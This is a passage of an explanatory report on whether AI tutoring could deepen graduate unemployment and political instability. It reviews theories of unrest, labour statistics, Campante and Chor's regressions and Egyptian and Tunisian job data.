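# AI tutoring, graduate unemployment and political instability

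## Education, jobs and unrest: the question and its terms

AI tutoring is one-to-one teaching or guided practice from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. A teacher may or may not be in the room. It costs little by the standards of schooling. The World Bank's *FAQ* (2026) on jobs puts the cost of a maths tutor that runs over WhatsApp in Ghana at 5 dollars per student per year, and claims results equal to an extra year of school. Education ministries that could never hire enough good teachers may soon be able to offer most of their pupils something close to private lessons.

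Many of those ministries serve countries where more schooling does not reliably lead to work. In August 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, warned that frustration over poor job prospects can lead to political unrest, and named Nepal, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, as Karki (2026) reported in *ILO links youth joblessness in Nepal to growing political frustration*. If AI tutors add to the number of educated people in countries that cannot employ the ones they have, could that help to destabilise those countries? Some researchers hold that educated people without matching work bring governments down. Others find that education makes countries more peaceful, and a third group blames uprisings on bad government and thinks schooling plays little or no part.

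### A chain of five links

The worry depends on five things all being true:

1. AI tutoring raises what students learn.
2. More learning produces more people with credentials, and with expectations to match.
3. Graduate jobs, meaning jobs that normally require education beyond secondary school, do not grow as fast as the number of graduates.
4. Some of the disappointed graduates become politically active.
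5. Their activity shakes the state.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Students may ignore the tutor, or use it to get their homework done without learning anything. Even if they learn, skill and credentials are separate things: a credential is the certificate or degree that employers use to sort applicants, and a country whose universities admit a fixed number of students each year will produce the same number of graduates however well its schools teach. Credentials can also multiply without any help from technology. China's gross enrolment ratio in higher education rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 60 percent, according to Packer (2024), in *Are universities to blame for rising youth unemployment in Asia?*

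On jobs, the disagreement is about whether skilled people attract employers. The Center for Global Development, in *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs*, argues that education changes what a worker could produce but does not determine whether the capital to employ that worker exists. South Korea's record could support the view that skilled people do attract employers. Its secondary and tertiary attainment rose sharply between 1986 and 1997, during a spell of strong employment growth (Chrimes, Kose and Stamm, 2026, *The Global Jobs Challenge*, a World Bank note). But Korea was also investing heavily, so its record cannot show whether schooling or investment brought the jobs.

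Two ideas explain why disappointed graduates might turn to politics. The opportunity cost of protest is the earnings a person gives up by spending time on political action, which is close to zero for somebody with no job. Relative deprivation is the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they get. People who feel deprived do not always have a low opportunity cost, since an engineer who drives a taxi may feel keenly deprived and still lose a day's fares by marching. Disappointed people can also emigrate, settle for a lesser job, or withdraw, as some young Chinese did in 2022 under the slogan *tang ping* ("lying flat").

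Political activity does not always threaten a state. Packer recounts that unemployment became a major issue in India's 2024 election, and that Prime Minister Narendra Modi did worse than expected but stayed in office. In Bangladesh the same summer, student protests over quotas for government jobs grew into a general revolt, and Sheikh Hasina, the country's autocratic leader, had lost power by the first week of August.

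Doubts about each step compound. If each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about 17 percent of the time. The 70 percent is invented, and the steps are not really independent (a weak economy makes both the third and the fourth more likely), but the arithmetic is a reason to be careful with a story that sounds plausible at every stage. Nobody has traced the whole chain from a tutoring programme to a country's politics, and AI tutors are too new for anyone to have done so. Existing research covers one or two steps at a time. For example, the economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor have studied how schooling and poor job prospects combine to produce protest.

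### Why joblessness is often highest among the educated

Graduate unemployment is the share of people with post-secondary education in the labour force who are looking for work and have none. The labour force is everyone who is working or looking for work, so full-time students and people who have given up looking are not counted. Surveys normally count anyone who did even an hour of paid work in the week the survey covers as employed.

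By that measure, education often goes with more unemployment in poorer countries. In Thailand 3.9 percent of people aged 15 to 24 were unemployed in 2025, against 13.2 percent of those in the same age group with post-secondary education, according to Jacques (2026), in *Graduating into Uncertainty*, an article in the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Jacques gives rates of about 36 percent for the most educated young people in Bangladesh and 43 percent in Sri Lanka. In India in 2022, youth unemployment was nine times as high among graduates as among those who could not read or write, Packer reports from an ILO study. Across low- and lower-middle-income countries as a group, more than a fifth of people under 30 with post-secondary qualifications are unemployed, far more than among those with a basic education, as the World Bank notes in *Will Generative AI make good jobs harder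 to find?*

The main reason is that many people cannot afford to be unemployed. Few poor countries pay unemployment benefit. Someone who left school at twelve and whose family has no savings will be selling vegetables or working a relative's plot within days, and will count as employed however little that brings in. Graduates more often have parents who can feed them while they look for work, and the jobs open to them are worth looking for.

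Many of them are looking for a government post, with a steady salary, a pension and little risk of dismissal. A job queue forms when educated people stay out of available work while they wait for one of these scarce, secure posts. Waiting can be rational. Suppose a graduate could earn 100 a month in a shop, or 300 a month for thirty years in a ministry. A year spent preparing for the civil service examination costs 1,200 in lost wages, and success is worth an extra 72,000 over a career. The year pays off if it raises the chance of success by about one in sixty, or about one in nineteen if the graduate discounts future income at 10 percent a year. When thousands of people make the same calculation about a few hundred posts, most of them lose a year's wages without getting a post.

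Long job searches raise the unemployment rate even if everybody finds work in the end. If 1,200 graduates and 1,200 early school leavers join the labour force every year, and the leavers take one month to find work while the graduates take eighteen, then 100 leavers and 1,800 graduates are unemployed at any moment. A high graduate unemployment rate can therefore mean that nearly all graduates take a long time to find work or that some never do, and those two situations may have quite different political effects.

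### What the rates leave out

The figures for people under 25 are especially prone to this problem. Graduates that young finished their degrees recently, so Thailand's 13.2 percent mostly reflects people in their first few years after study, when many in any country are still looking for work.

IMF staff put unemployment among highly educated young Bangladeshis at 25 percent in 2024, according to The Daily Star's *IMF staff report*, well below the 36 percent that Jacques gives. Different surveys, age limits or definitions of "highly educated" could account for the difference. Even this lower rate was more than triple that of less educated young people, the IMF staff found. Overall unemployment in the country was 3.69 percent.

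Unemployment rates exclude people who are not looking for work. South Korea's youth unemployment was 8 percent in 2021, below the 12 percent average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But only 44 percent of its young people had jobs, nine percentage points below the OECD average, and Packer cites reports that young Koreans who cannot find work to match their aspirations leave the labour market.

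Underemployment here means working in a job that does not need one's level of education, though the World Bank and the ILO more often use the word for people who want more hours than they get. It is common in rich countries too. The World Bank reports that over half of recent American college graduates are in jobs that do not require a degree. In sub-Saharan Africa the youth unemployment rate is below 10 percent, among the lowest of any region, but the ILO has cautioned that such rates can coexist with discouragement and poor-quality work, as Human Resources Online reported. The World Bank's figures for the region support this, with nearly three in four workers aged 25 to 29 self-employed or in temporary positions.

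Where few people get past secondary school, a 40 percent unemployment rate among graduates may represent a small group, and most young people without work may not be graduates. Whether such a group matters politically depends on things the rate does not measure, such as whether its members live close together in the capital.

### How many jobs are missing

The statistic that dominates discussion of this subject comes from the World Bank's 2025 annual report. The bank's president, Ajay Banga, wrote there that 1.2 billion young people would enter the workforce of developing countries over a decade in which those countries would create only 400 million jobs. This "leaves 800m young people without a clear path to opportunity" (quoted in GlobalMarkets, *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs*). Banga has since given the period as fifteen years (World Bank, *The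 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*), and a report of a talk in May 2026 gave a range of 400 to 600 million jobs (GovInsider, *Job creation should be a priority for all, says World Bank*).

The Bank's researchers make a narrower claim in the full report, also titled *The Global Jobs Challenge* (Chrimes, Kose and colleagues, 2026). Their 1.2 billion is everyone in emerging and developing economies who will be aged 15 to 24 in 2035. In what they call an illustrative extrapolation, just over 400 million of those people would have a job that year and about 300 million would be neither working nor studying. The remaining 500 million or so would still be in education or training, as the Center for Global Development points out. Subtracting 400 million from 1.2 billion therefore counts fifteen-year-olds in school as missing jobs. The 400 million is also a count of young people at work, some in posts that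 older workers have vacated, not a forecast of new jobs.

The 300 million is the more telling number, up from about 240 million in 2025. Chrimes and colleagues also set out two other ways of sizing the problem over 2025 to 2035, both of which allow for people who leave the workforce:

| Way of counting | All emerging and developing economies | Sub-Saharan Africa | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
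| Young people reaching working age | 1.2 billion | 332 million | 158 million |
| Net growth in the population aged 15 to 64 | 447 million | 234 million | 119 million |
| That growth, scaled by the share of people who had work in 2010–19 | 269 million | 168 million | 74 million |

The last row comes closest to estimating how many jobs these economies need to add to keep the same share of their people in work. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. For India alone, one study that the report cites found that changing the assumed share of people who want work changed the number of jobs required by 2030 from 60 million to 148 million.

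None of these totals counts graduate jobs separately, and the outlook for those may be worse. Finance, information technology and professional services, which hire many graduates, employ 13 to 20 percent of workers in high-income countries and at most 4 percent in lower-middle- and low-income ones, according to the World Bank. Graduates also work as teachers, nurses and civil servants, but the number of those jobs depends on government budgets. Chrimes and colleagues find that graduate employment also responds less to economic growth. In developing economies, an extra percentage point of output growth goes with about 0.2 points more employment growth among people with a basic education, and an increase about a quarter smaller among people with a tertiary education.

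### Protest, civil war, terrorism and the fall of leaders

"Political instability" covers events that have different causes and involve different people. Mass protest needs large numbers of people who can spare the time, reach one another and believe that others will turn up. Civil war needs people willing to fight for months or years. Researchers commonly count a conflict between a government and a rebel group as an armed conflict once 25 people have died in battle in a year, and as a war once 1,000 have. Terrorism is violence against civilians for a political end. A handful of people can carry it out, so a country's average level of schooling may have little to do with it.

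Whether a leader falls irregularly, through a coup or an uprising rather than a lost election, often depends on what soldiers and officials do. In Madagascar in 2025, power and water shortages set off mass protests, but an elite military unit removed President Andry Rajoelina. In Nepal, a ban on social media escalated the protests that brought down K.P. Sharma Oli's government in September 2025. GlobalMarkets identifies a shortage of stable, well-paid work as an underlying cause in both cases, though it was not the immediate trigger in either.

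Education may affect protest and civil war differently. A graduate who cannot find a graduate job has the contacts and the grievance to join a march, but can still earn more in an office or a shop than in a rebel army. The same expansion of schooling could therefore make protest more likely and civil war less likely, so a study that found one effect would not contradict a study that found the other.

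The methods differ too. Research on tutoring can use randomized trials, which assign students or classes to a programme at random. Students in the programme and those outside it are then alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the programme. They report the gain in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out test scores are, so that they can compare results from tests marked on different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to above about 58 percent of it.

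Researchers cannot randomly assign a surplus of graduates to countries. To study the political links, they compare countries or districts over time, or look for policies that happened to create a comparison, such as a school-building programme that reached some districts years before others. They then have to rule out other causes of both the joblessness and the unrest, such as a corrupt government or a collapse in export prices.

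## The argument that educated people without jobs destabilise governments

In a 1958 debate on education in Eastern Nigeria, a cabinet member pointed out that Britain had industrialised before it offered free schooling. "Never free education first, as there must be jobs," the minister said, warning that unemployed school leavers would become a political problem. Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, quoted the speech in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), which is probably the best-known statement of the view that educated people without work bring governments down.

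### Rising expectations

James Davies, another American political scientist, had proposed a psychological explanation six years earlier in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962). He argued that revolutions come when a long improvement in living conditions ends in "a short period of sharp reversal", rather than when people are poorest. People whose lives have improved for twenty years expect the next year to be better still, and when it is worse, they have less than they expected. The theory is known as the J-curve because living standards on a graph climb and then drop like an upside-down J. Campante and Chor connect it to schooling in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, arguing that families that have put their children through secondary school or university expect more for them than their grandparents did.

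*Income Growth and Revolutions* tested Davies's idea statistically on data from 150 countries between 1919 and 2003. Revolutions followed J-curves more often than chance would suggest, but largely because every J-curve ends in an economic crisis. The long rise beforehand added little to the risk. This is evidence against the general idea that past improvement makes a slump more dangerous. The test used income, though, so it doesn't show whether schooling raises expectations in a way that income does not.

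Huntington thought that purely traditional societies would be stable, as rich, literate countries were, but that the transition between the two caused instability. Huntington wrote that "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability". Much of the evidence consisted of correlations, which run from −1 (two things move in exactly opposite directions) to 1 (they move exactly together). Across 66 countries, the correlation between the share of children in primary school and the frequency of revolution was −0.84. Across 70 countries, the correlation between the growth rate of primary enrolment and political instability was 0.61. Instability was also more common in partly literate countries than at either extreme. The countries that researchers had classed as unstable included 3 of the 6 where fewer than 10 percent of people could read, 22 of the 23 where 25 to 60 percent could,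 and 5 of the 23 where more than 90 percent could.

Huntington argued that the more education an unemployed or alienated person had, "the more extreme the destabilizing behavior which results". In this account, university graduates prepare revolutions, secondary and technical school graduates plan coups, and people who left after primary school cause frequent but minor trouble. Huntington's example of the minor trouble was West Africa, where primary-school leavers committed arson and assault and intimidated political opponents. The example for university graduates was South Korea, where law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and students were the main source of unrest in the early 1960s.

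Huntington argued that schooling leads to violence "in the absence of strong and adaptable political institutions", which can give newly active citizens an alternative to rioting. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, schools expanded quickly between 1948 and 1956, and the educated middle classes grew more demanding. This first led to the government's defeat in the 1956 election, but six turbulent years followed.

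The correlations are weak evidence for such a large claim. The countries where enrolment grew fastest in those decades were mostly poor, and many were newly independent, with untested constitutions and armies. Enrolment growth may simply have coincided with other destabilising changes, and Huntington's own list of these includes urbanisation, mass media and the centralisation of power. The case studies are also weak evidence. Huntington suggested that Ethiopia was calmer than Burma in the 1950s perhaps because fewer than 5 percent of Ethiopians could read, against 45 percent of Burmese. But Ethiopia's soldiers deposed the emperor in 1974, when most of the population was still illiterate, after years of protest by a small number of students. Keeping most people out of school had not protected the regime.

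Kelley tested a related part of the theory in a university thesis on 27 European societies. Huntington expected instability where people's aspirations rose faster than the economy could satisfy them, and he expected repression to limit it. Kelley's correlations did not show the predicted pattern, and instability was higher where there was more repression. But the theory is about countries that are just beginning to modernise, so results from Europe are only weak evidence against it.

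If Huntington was right that speed matters, AI tutors are more worrying than building schools. A ministry can put a tutor on a million phones within a year, far faster than it can train teachers.

### Too many candidates for the top

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to building mathematical models of history, puts more weight on the positions available than on people's expectations. He uses the term "elite overproduction" for the presence of "more elites and elite aspirants than the society can provide positions for", according to the *Structural-Demographic Theory* page on his website. Aspirants include people who claim a high position on the basis of new wealth or educational credentials. Some of those who miss out become what Turchin calls counter-elites, ambitious and often well-educated people who turn against the system.

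Turchin (2023) argues in *End Times* that elite overproduction acts alongside two other pressures: popular immiseration (stagnant or falling living standards for ordinary people) and a weakening state, whose debts grow while public trust in it declines. The three reinforce one another. A glut of workers holds down wages, which enriches employers and lets more people accumulate the money to aspire to elite status. The state is a large source of elite positions, so a government that can no longer pay its bills also cannot hire the people waiting for its jobs. The pressures build for decades, and then an event that might have caused little trouble in another year sets off a revolt.

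Turchin measures this pressure with a Political Stress Indicator, which multiplies together three numbers, one for each condition. A surplus of graduates therefore raises the indicator only slightly where wages are rising and the state is solvent, while doubling all three numbers raises it eightfold. In 2010 Turchin forecast a spike in instability in the United States by the early 2020s. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the forecast against a database of political events and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically in the United States, Britain and several large Western European countries.

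That is a better record than most theories of revolution have, since Turchin published the forecast in advance. But it is one forecast about one decade, and a rise in all these countries at once could have a common cause unrelated to surplus elites, such as the financial crisis or social media. The theory's other successes are "retrodictions" of about twenty past societies whose outcomes the researchers already knew. In 2023, Turchin and Daniel Hoyer published a guide to testing the theory on future unrest. They write that it "is likely to fail in many ways" and hope to learn from the errors.

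The reviewer of Turchin's *End Times* for Compact, an American magazine, found its definition of the elite too loose to test. Turchin first defines the elite as the richest tenth of the population, then widens it to anyone with coercive, economic, bureaucratic or ideological power, which includes civil servants, journalists and perhaps online influencers. Some elite positions, such as seats in a parliament, are fixed in number, but others, such as company directorships, can always increase. The reviewer also doubted the examples. Fidel Castro was a successful young lawyer from a wealthy family, so the system had not shut him out. And where popular anger and ambitious leaders appear together, it is hard to tell whether the leaders caused the crisis or took advantage of it. The reviewer thought the theory worked better for Egypt before 2011, where universities had expanded while the state stopped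 hiring their graduates.

The loose definition of an elite aspirant fits some graduates in poor countries better than others. A graduate who has waited years for a ministry post is clearly an aspirant without a position. But as enrolment grows, a degree stops being a claim to elite status. When most young people go on to higher education, as in China, few of them can expect to join the top tenth, and some will lower their hopes.

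### Why protest can be cheap for graduates

Davies, Huntington and Turchin all rely on frustration. Campante and Chor offer a mechanism that would work even if graduates were no angrier than anyone else. It starts from human capital, the knowledge and skills that make a person more productive. Some of what people learn at school is useful in politics as well as at work. Someone who can read a law, write a leaflet, run a meeting and address a crowd is more useful to a protest movement. When employers pay badly for these skills or aren't hiring, people who have them give up less income by spending a day on politics. Huntington had already noticed something similar, writing that rapid growth can draw into business talents "which might otherwise go into coup-making".

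*Schooling and Political Participation Revisited* (Chor and Campante, 2008) models people as choosing how to divide their human capital between production and politics. A simpler version, in which people only decide whether to take part in politics, is enough to show the logic.

Suppose a person has *s* years of schooling beyond primary school. An hour of work pays *b* + *ws*, where *b* is what anybody can earn and *w* is what employers add for each year of schooling. A political activity takes *H* hours. Taking part is worth *g*(*p* + *qs*) to the person, where *p* is what any participant contributes, *q* is what each year of schooling adds to that contribution, and *g* is how badly the person wants change. The person takes part if

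*g*(*p* + *qs*) > *H*(*b* + *ws*).

Collecting the terms in *s* shows that an extra year of schooling pushes a person towards taking part if *gq* is larger than *Hw*. If employers pay more for schooling, *w* rises, and each extra year pushes a person less strongly towards taking part, or may even push them away from it. The effect of *w* grows with *H*, so it is large for an activity that takes a whole day and very small for one that takes half an hour.

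The numbers in this example are invented. One person left school after primary (*s* = 0) and another is a graduate (*s* = 10). Anyone can earn 1 dollar an hour. In a strong market, employers add 40 cents an hour for each year of schooling after primary, so the graduate earns 5 dollars. In a weak market they add 10 cents, so the graduate earns 2 dollars. A demonstration takes eight hours and is worth 6 dollars to the early leaver and 22 dollars to the graduate. Voting takes half an hour and is worth 3 dollars to the early leaver and 5 dollars to the graduate.

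| | Worth to the person | Earnings lost, strong market | Earnings lost, weak market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early leaver, demonstration | $6 | $8 | $8 |
| Graduate, demonstration | $22 | $40 | $16 |
| Early leaver, voting | $3 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Graduate, voting | $5 | $2.50 | $1 |

When the labour market is strong, neither the graduate nor the early leaver demonstrates. When it is weak, the graduate demonstrates, because a day of protest then costs them 16 dollars and is worth 22, but the early leaver stays at work. Both vote in either market, because voting costs too little for the state of the labour market to matter.

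On a pure grievance account, people join the same march because bad times make them angry, which in the model means a higher *g*. If *g* rises by half in the strong market, the demonstration is worth 9 dollars to the early leaver, who joins it, and 33 dollars to the graduate, who still stays at work because the day would cost 40. In this example, general anger brings out the less educated first, while a collapse in the value of schooling brings out the graduates. If grievance alone were the cause, angry people might also be expected to vote, sign petitions and argue about politics more, whereas the opportunity-cost account predicts a change mainly in activities that take time and effort.

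Campante and Chor argue that grievance alone cannot explain why educated people react to a bad economy with the most demanding forms of political activity.

The model leaves out a good deal. Unemployed people lose no earnings by marching, so in the model unemployed graduates differ from other unemployed people only in how useful they are to a protest. But one more marcher rarely changes what a government does, so people must value taking part largely for other reasons, such as solidarity or the wish to be counted. The model also counts only lost earnings as a cost, although in many countries protesters risk prison too. A graduate waiting for a government post may have more to fear from a police record than a street trader has.

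### What people tell surveys

The most direct support comes from surveys that ask people about both their incomes and their political activity. Campante and Chor (2012), in *Schooling, Political Participation, and the Economy*, found that schooling raises political participation less in countries where employers pay a higher premium for skill, and less among people in skilled occupations. In both cases, educated people give up more when they spend time on politics instead of work.

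Chor and Campante then turned to people who earn less than their schooling would suggest. In *The people want the fall of the regime* (2011), they pooled nearly 200,000 responses from more than 80 countries in the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their beliefs and behaviour since the 1980s. They predicted each person's income from age, gender, education, occupation and other characteristics, and compared it with the income the person reported. Educated people who earned well below the prediction were especially likely to have attended demonstrations, joined strikes or occupied buildings, but not detectably more likely to sign petitions or discuss politics.

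The income measure compares what a person earns with what similar people earn, so it could reflect relative deprivation as well as opportunity cost. The best evidence for opportunity cost is therefore the split between demanding and undemanding activities. Causation could also run the other way, since committed activists may choose poorly paid work that leaves them time for politics, and employers may refuse to hire known troublemakers.

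A second comparison is between countries. Campante and Chor used the 2005–07 round of the survey, which asked people whether they had attended a lawful demonstration. They scored "would never do" as 0, "might do" as 1 and "have done" as 2, and averaged the scores of respondents with at least some secondary education in each of 40 countries. They then grouped the countries by whether they were above or below the world median for the gain in average schooling between 1980 and 2010, and for the unemployment rate in 2005–09.

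| Countries with | Demonstration score (0 to 2) | Share who voted in the last parliamentary election |
|---|---|---|
| Large schooling gains, high unemployment | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Large schooling gains, low unemployment | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Small schooling gains, high unemployment | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Small schooling gains, low unemployment | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Willingness to demonstrate is noticeably higher only in countries where schooling rose quickly and unemployment was high. Voting is no higher there and is, if anything, slightly lower. The model predicts this pattern, but the differences are small. The gap between 0.85 and 0.74 would result if about one respondent in nine moved up a single step, from "never" to "might" or from "might" to "have done". With 40 countries in four groups, a few with long traditions of street protest could produce it, such as France and Spain, which are both among the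 twenty countries with the largest schooling gains. The schooling figures are also uneven. Germany ranks second in the world for gains, probably because the data class much of its older vocational training as lower-level schooling and so understate how educated Germans were in 1980.

### Schooling, unemployment and changes of leader

Campante and Chor also studied changes of leader, because people's willingness to demonstrate does not always bring down a government. For 70 countries, they recorded whether the chief executive changed during each five-year period from 1990–94 to 2005–09, which gave 274 observations. They estimated how the probability of a change varied with the unemployment rate, the gain in average schooling over the previous five years, and the product of the two. They included a constant for each country, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stays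 the same, such as its geography, and a constant for each period, which removes anything that affected all countries at once.

High unemployment went with more changes of leader. Schooling gains alone showed no relation to turnover, but when Campante and Chor added a term combining schooling gains with unemployment, that combination went with more changes of leader. The result was significant at the 1 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce one so strong less than one time in a hundred. It remained significant at the 5 percent level after they allowed for changes in the shares of the population aged 15 to 24 and 25 to 39. Changes in the younger group's share made no detectable difference. Growth in the older group's share went with more turnover when unemployment was high, which fits the opportunity-cost account, since people of that age are the most fully in the labour market.

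In the basic version, the effect of an extra year of schooling is −1.448 + 0.130 × the unemployment rate, on the scale that the statistical model uses. The effect is zero at an unemployment rate of about 11 percent, or 12 percent with the population controls. Below that rate, more schooling went with fewer changes of leader, a result that the argument's supporters seldom mention. Many poor countries report unemployment far below 11 percent. Bangladesh is one of them, so on these estimates schooling should have steadied the government that fell in 2024. The national rate is probably the wrong measure, since it doesn't show how many graduates are unemployed, but few countries publish comparable graduate rates going back to 1990.

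The effect is also smaller than summaries of the paper can make it seem. Campante and Chor calculate that an increase of about six percentage points in unemployment goes with a rise of about 36 percent in the probability that the leader changes. Unemployment itself accounts for seven-tenths of that rise, and its combination with rising schooling accounts for the rest. If the 36 percent is a relative increase, a country with a 50 percent chance of a new leader over five years would go to about 68 percent, with schooling responsible for roughly 5 of the 18 extra points. Campante and Chor call the regressions illustrative and warn against relying on the specific numbers.

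The outcome in these regressions is any change of leader, so they do not measure revolt. A prime minister who loses an election and a president who dies in office count the same as a dictator who flees the country. The regressions also provide no evidence about Egypt and Tunisia, the countries that prompted the question, because Hosni Mubarak and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali held office throughout 1990–2009. When a model of this type has a separate constant for each country, a country whose leader never changed drops out, because its constant alone accounts for its whole record.

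Causation could also run the other way. Investors may leave and employers may stop hiring because a government already looks shaky, so that the coming change of leader raises unemployment. Campante and Chor say that more work is needed to establish what causes what. They found a similar pattern over a longer period, 1976 to 2010, using falling income per head in place of unemployment, and the combination again tended to precede a move towards democracy.

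Most countries that had both large schooling gains and high unemployment did not have a revolution, which Campante and Chor attribute to elections. They counted 27 such countries in 2005–09. The 19 outside the Middle East averaged 8.3 on a ten-point scale of democracy, and 13 of them changed leaders in those five years. The 8 in the Middle East averaged 1.1, and only 2 changed leaders, one of which was Iraq, then emerging from foreign occupation. Campante and Chor suggest that voters in the democracies could remove unpopular leaders peacefully, while in the Middle East discontent built up until people protested in the streets.

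The explanation is plausible, but the numbers cannot confirm it. Democracies change leaders often whatever the state of the economy, because of term limits and close elections. To show that schooling and unemployment contributed to the 13 changes, Campante and Chor would need to compare them with how often democracies with plenty of jobs changed leaders over the same years, and they do not. If they are right, a surplus of graduates threatens the state mainly where people cannot vote the government out, and elsewhere threatens only the party in power.

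### Forecasts from the argument

Unlike most theories of unrest, this one has produced several forecasts. The earliest found for this report is about Kenya. *Sources of Socio-Political Instability in an African State* (1977) predicted "a continually escalating state of social and political unrest" there as unemployed school leavers moved towards rebellion. President Jomo Kenyatta died in office the following year, and Vice-President Daniel arap Moi succeeded him as the constitution provided. Junior airmen attempted a coup in 1982 with support from university students in Nairobi, but it failed, and Moi stayed in power until 2002. The article identified a real source of unrest but badly overestimated its effects.

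Campante and Chor made two cautious forecasts. One concerned Kazakhstan, the only country outside the Middle East that combined large schooling gains and high unemployment with a similar lack of democracy. They "would not be shocked to see some political instability" there before long. About ten years later, in January 2022, protests over a sharp rise in vehicle fuel prices spread from the oil town of Zhanaozen across the country. Crowds stormed government buildings in Almaty, the largest city, the cabinet resigned, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called in troops from a Russian-led alliance. More than 200 people died. Tokayev stayed in office and used the crisis to sideline the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev.

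The forecast deserves some credit for naming the right country, but it gave no date, and "some political instability" is likely sooner or later in an autocracy with an ageing ruler. The events also fit the mechanism poorly. Official unemployment in Kazakhstan had been around 5 percent for years, and the protests started over fuel prices in a town of oil workers, with no special role for jobless graduates.

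Campante and Chor wrote that instability in China might well rise if the economy did not create enough jobs for an increasingly educated population. The economy has come close to failing in that way. Official unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 in Chinese cities reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, after which the government stopped publishing the figure for several months. Yet there has been little instability. In November 2022 protesters in many cities and on university campuses held up blank sheets of paper, but they were protesting against the Covid lockdowns, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. The Communist Party's hold on power was never in doubt. China is the harder test of the argument because its supply of graduates grew fastest. The likeliest explanation for the calm is that police action against people who organise deters protest, which the model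 leaves out.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), by the economist Timur Kuran, gives a reason to expect forecasts of this kind to go wrong. It argues that people who have come to dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. Each of them sees only other people's apparent loyalty, so a regime can seem secure until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger, more people stop pretending, and support collapses. If Kuran is right, a bad labour market could make a country more fragile for years without any visible sign. China's calm would then be weak evidence against the argument, and nobody could use a surplus of graduates to predict when a government will fall.

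## The Arab Spring as a test of the argument

Kuran's account of hidden discontent fits the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and reached Egypt, Libya, Yemen, Bahrain and Syria within months. President Ben Ali fled Tunisia on 14 January 2011 after 23 years in power, and President Mubarak of Egypt resigned on 11 February after 29 years. Few people had forecast either event. Mass protests that forced out a president are closer to what people fear from a surplus of graduates than the ordinary changes of leader in Campante and Chor's regressions.

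In *The Future of Work*, the economist Ragui Assaad describes millions of educated young people who could not use their schooling to get the kind of job their parents had. Assaad calls the gap between what they expected and what they got "the main source of the anger and frustration driving the Arab uprisings". If so, work for educated people should have become scarcer or worse before 2011, and people without suitable work should have been prominent among the protesters.

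### The promise of a government job

Egypt's schools expanded quickly after army officers overthrew the monarchy in 1952. Primary schools had one million pupils that year and nearly 3.5 million by 1965/66, according to *The Effects of Public Sector Hiring and Compensation Policies* (Assaad, 1995). Enrolment in higher education rose from 50,000 to 97,000 in the nine years to 1961/62. The government then guaranteed every university graduate a public job. In 1964 it extended the guarantee to people leaving vocational secondary schools and technical institutes, who made up about two-thirds of those eligible. Assaad uses "graduates" for everyone eligible, including those without university degrees.

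Almost nothing limited the scheme's cost. The Ministry of Manpower asked public agencies and state firms how many people they wanted, and because each appointee came with a budget allocation, they had no reason to keep their requests low. Applicants still outnumbered requests by 1.2 to 1 in 1977 and by 5.1 to 1 in 1981. Eligible graduates, under Assaad's broad definition, made up 17 percent of annual labour force growth when the scheme began and 77 percent in 1983.

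Oil revenue fell in the early 1980s, and the government could no longer pay for the promise. It thought abolishing the promise was too politically risky, so it let the real value of public salaries fall and made graduates wait longer. By 1987 university graduates were waiting five years for an appointment. In 1995 no one who had finished university after 1983 had yet received an offer. Many graduates took private jobs in the meantime and kept their names on the list. When officials tried to remove the employees of some private firms from the list, the graduates at those firms resigned en masse.

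*Making sense of Arab labor markets* (Assaad 2014) traces the first jobs of Egyptians with at least secondary schooling. Over 60 percent of those who started work in the 1970s began in the public sector, but fewer than 20 percent of those who started in the early 2000s did. The share who began in formal private jobs was about a fifth in the 1970s and hardly changed. Most of the rest went into informal work, which seldom offers a contract or a pension. By the 1990s, people were no more likely to have a government job ten years after starting work than at the beginning, so waiting no longer improved their chances of getting one.

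Assaad believes the guarantee also increased the number of graduates by making a diploma worth more. Elkhateeb, Elmallakh and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of Public Employment Guarantee*, found little evidence of this. They compared people of different ages when the guarantee began, in districts that then had more or fewer secondary schools. The guarantee moved educated men in cities from private firms to state-owned ones, but it did not noticeably raise schooling. Without it, Egypt would probably have had a similar number of educated people, though perhaps more of them would have worked in private firms.

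Tunisia's state retreated less dramatically. In 1986 it sought loans from the IMF and the World Bank and agreed to liberalise its economy. *Explaining Divergent Revolutionary Coalitions* (Beissinger, Jamal and Mazur, 2015) reports that the public payroll kept growing, but more slowly than the labour force. Just before the uprising, about 140,000 people joined the labour market each year, while employers created 80,000 to 85,000 jobs, most of them around the capital. Small and medium-sized firms, which might have hired more people, had done well in the 1990s, but privatisation in the 2000s favoured a few families close to the president and his wife at the expense of these firms.

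### Unemployment by level of schooling

The average Egyptian aged 15 or over had 2.65 years of schooling in 1980 and 7.08 in 2010, in the data that Campante and Chor use. In Tunisia the average rose from 3.25 years to 7.32. Assaad's 2014 article uses census records to show how unemployment varied with schooling in Egypt and in two monarchies whose kings survived 2011. The figures are percentages of the labour force aged 15 to 29:

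| Schooling | Egypt, 1996 | Egypt, 2006 | Jordan, 2004 | Morocco, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than primary | 4 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Primary | 10 | 17 | 35 | 36 |
| Secondary | 53 | 29 | 35 | 38 |
| University | 33 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| All | 29 | 23 | 34 | 27 |

Beissinger and colleagues put Tunisia's unemployment rate at 44 percent among university-educated people aged 18 to 29, compared with 30 percent among young people as a whole.

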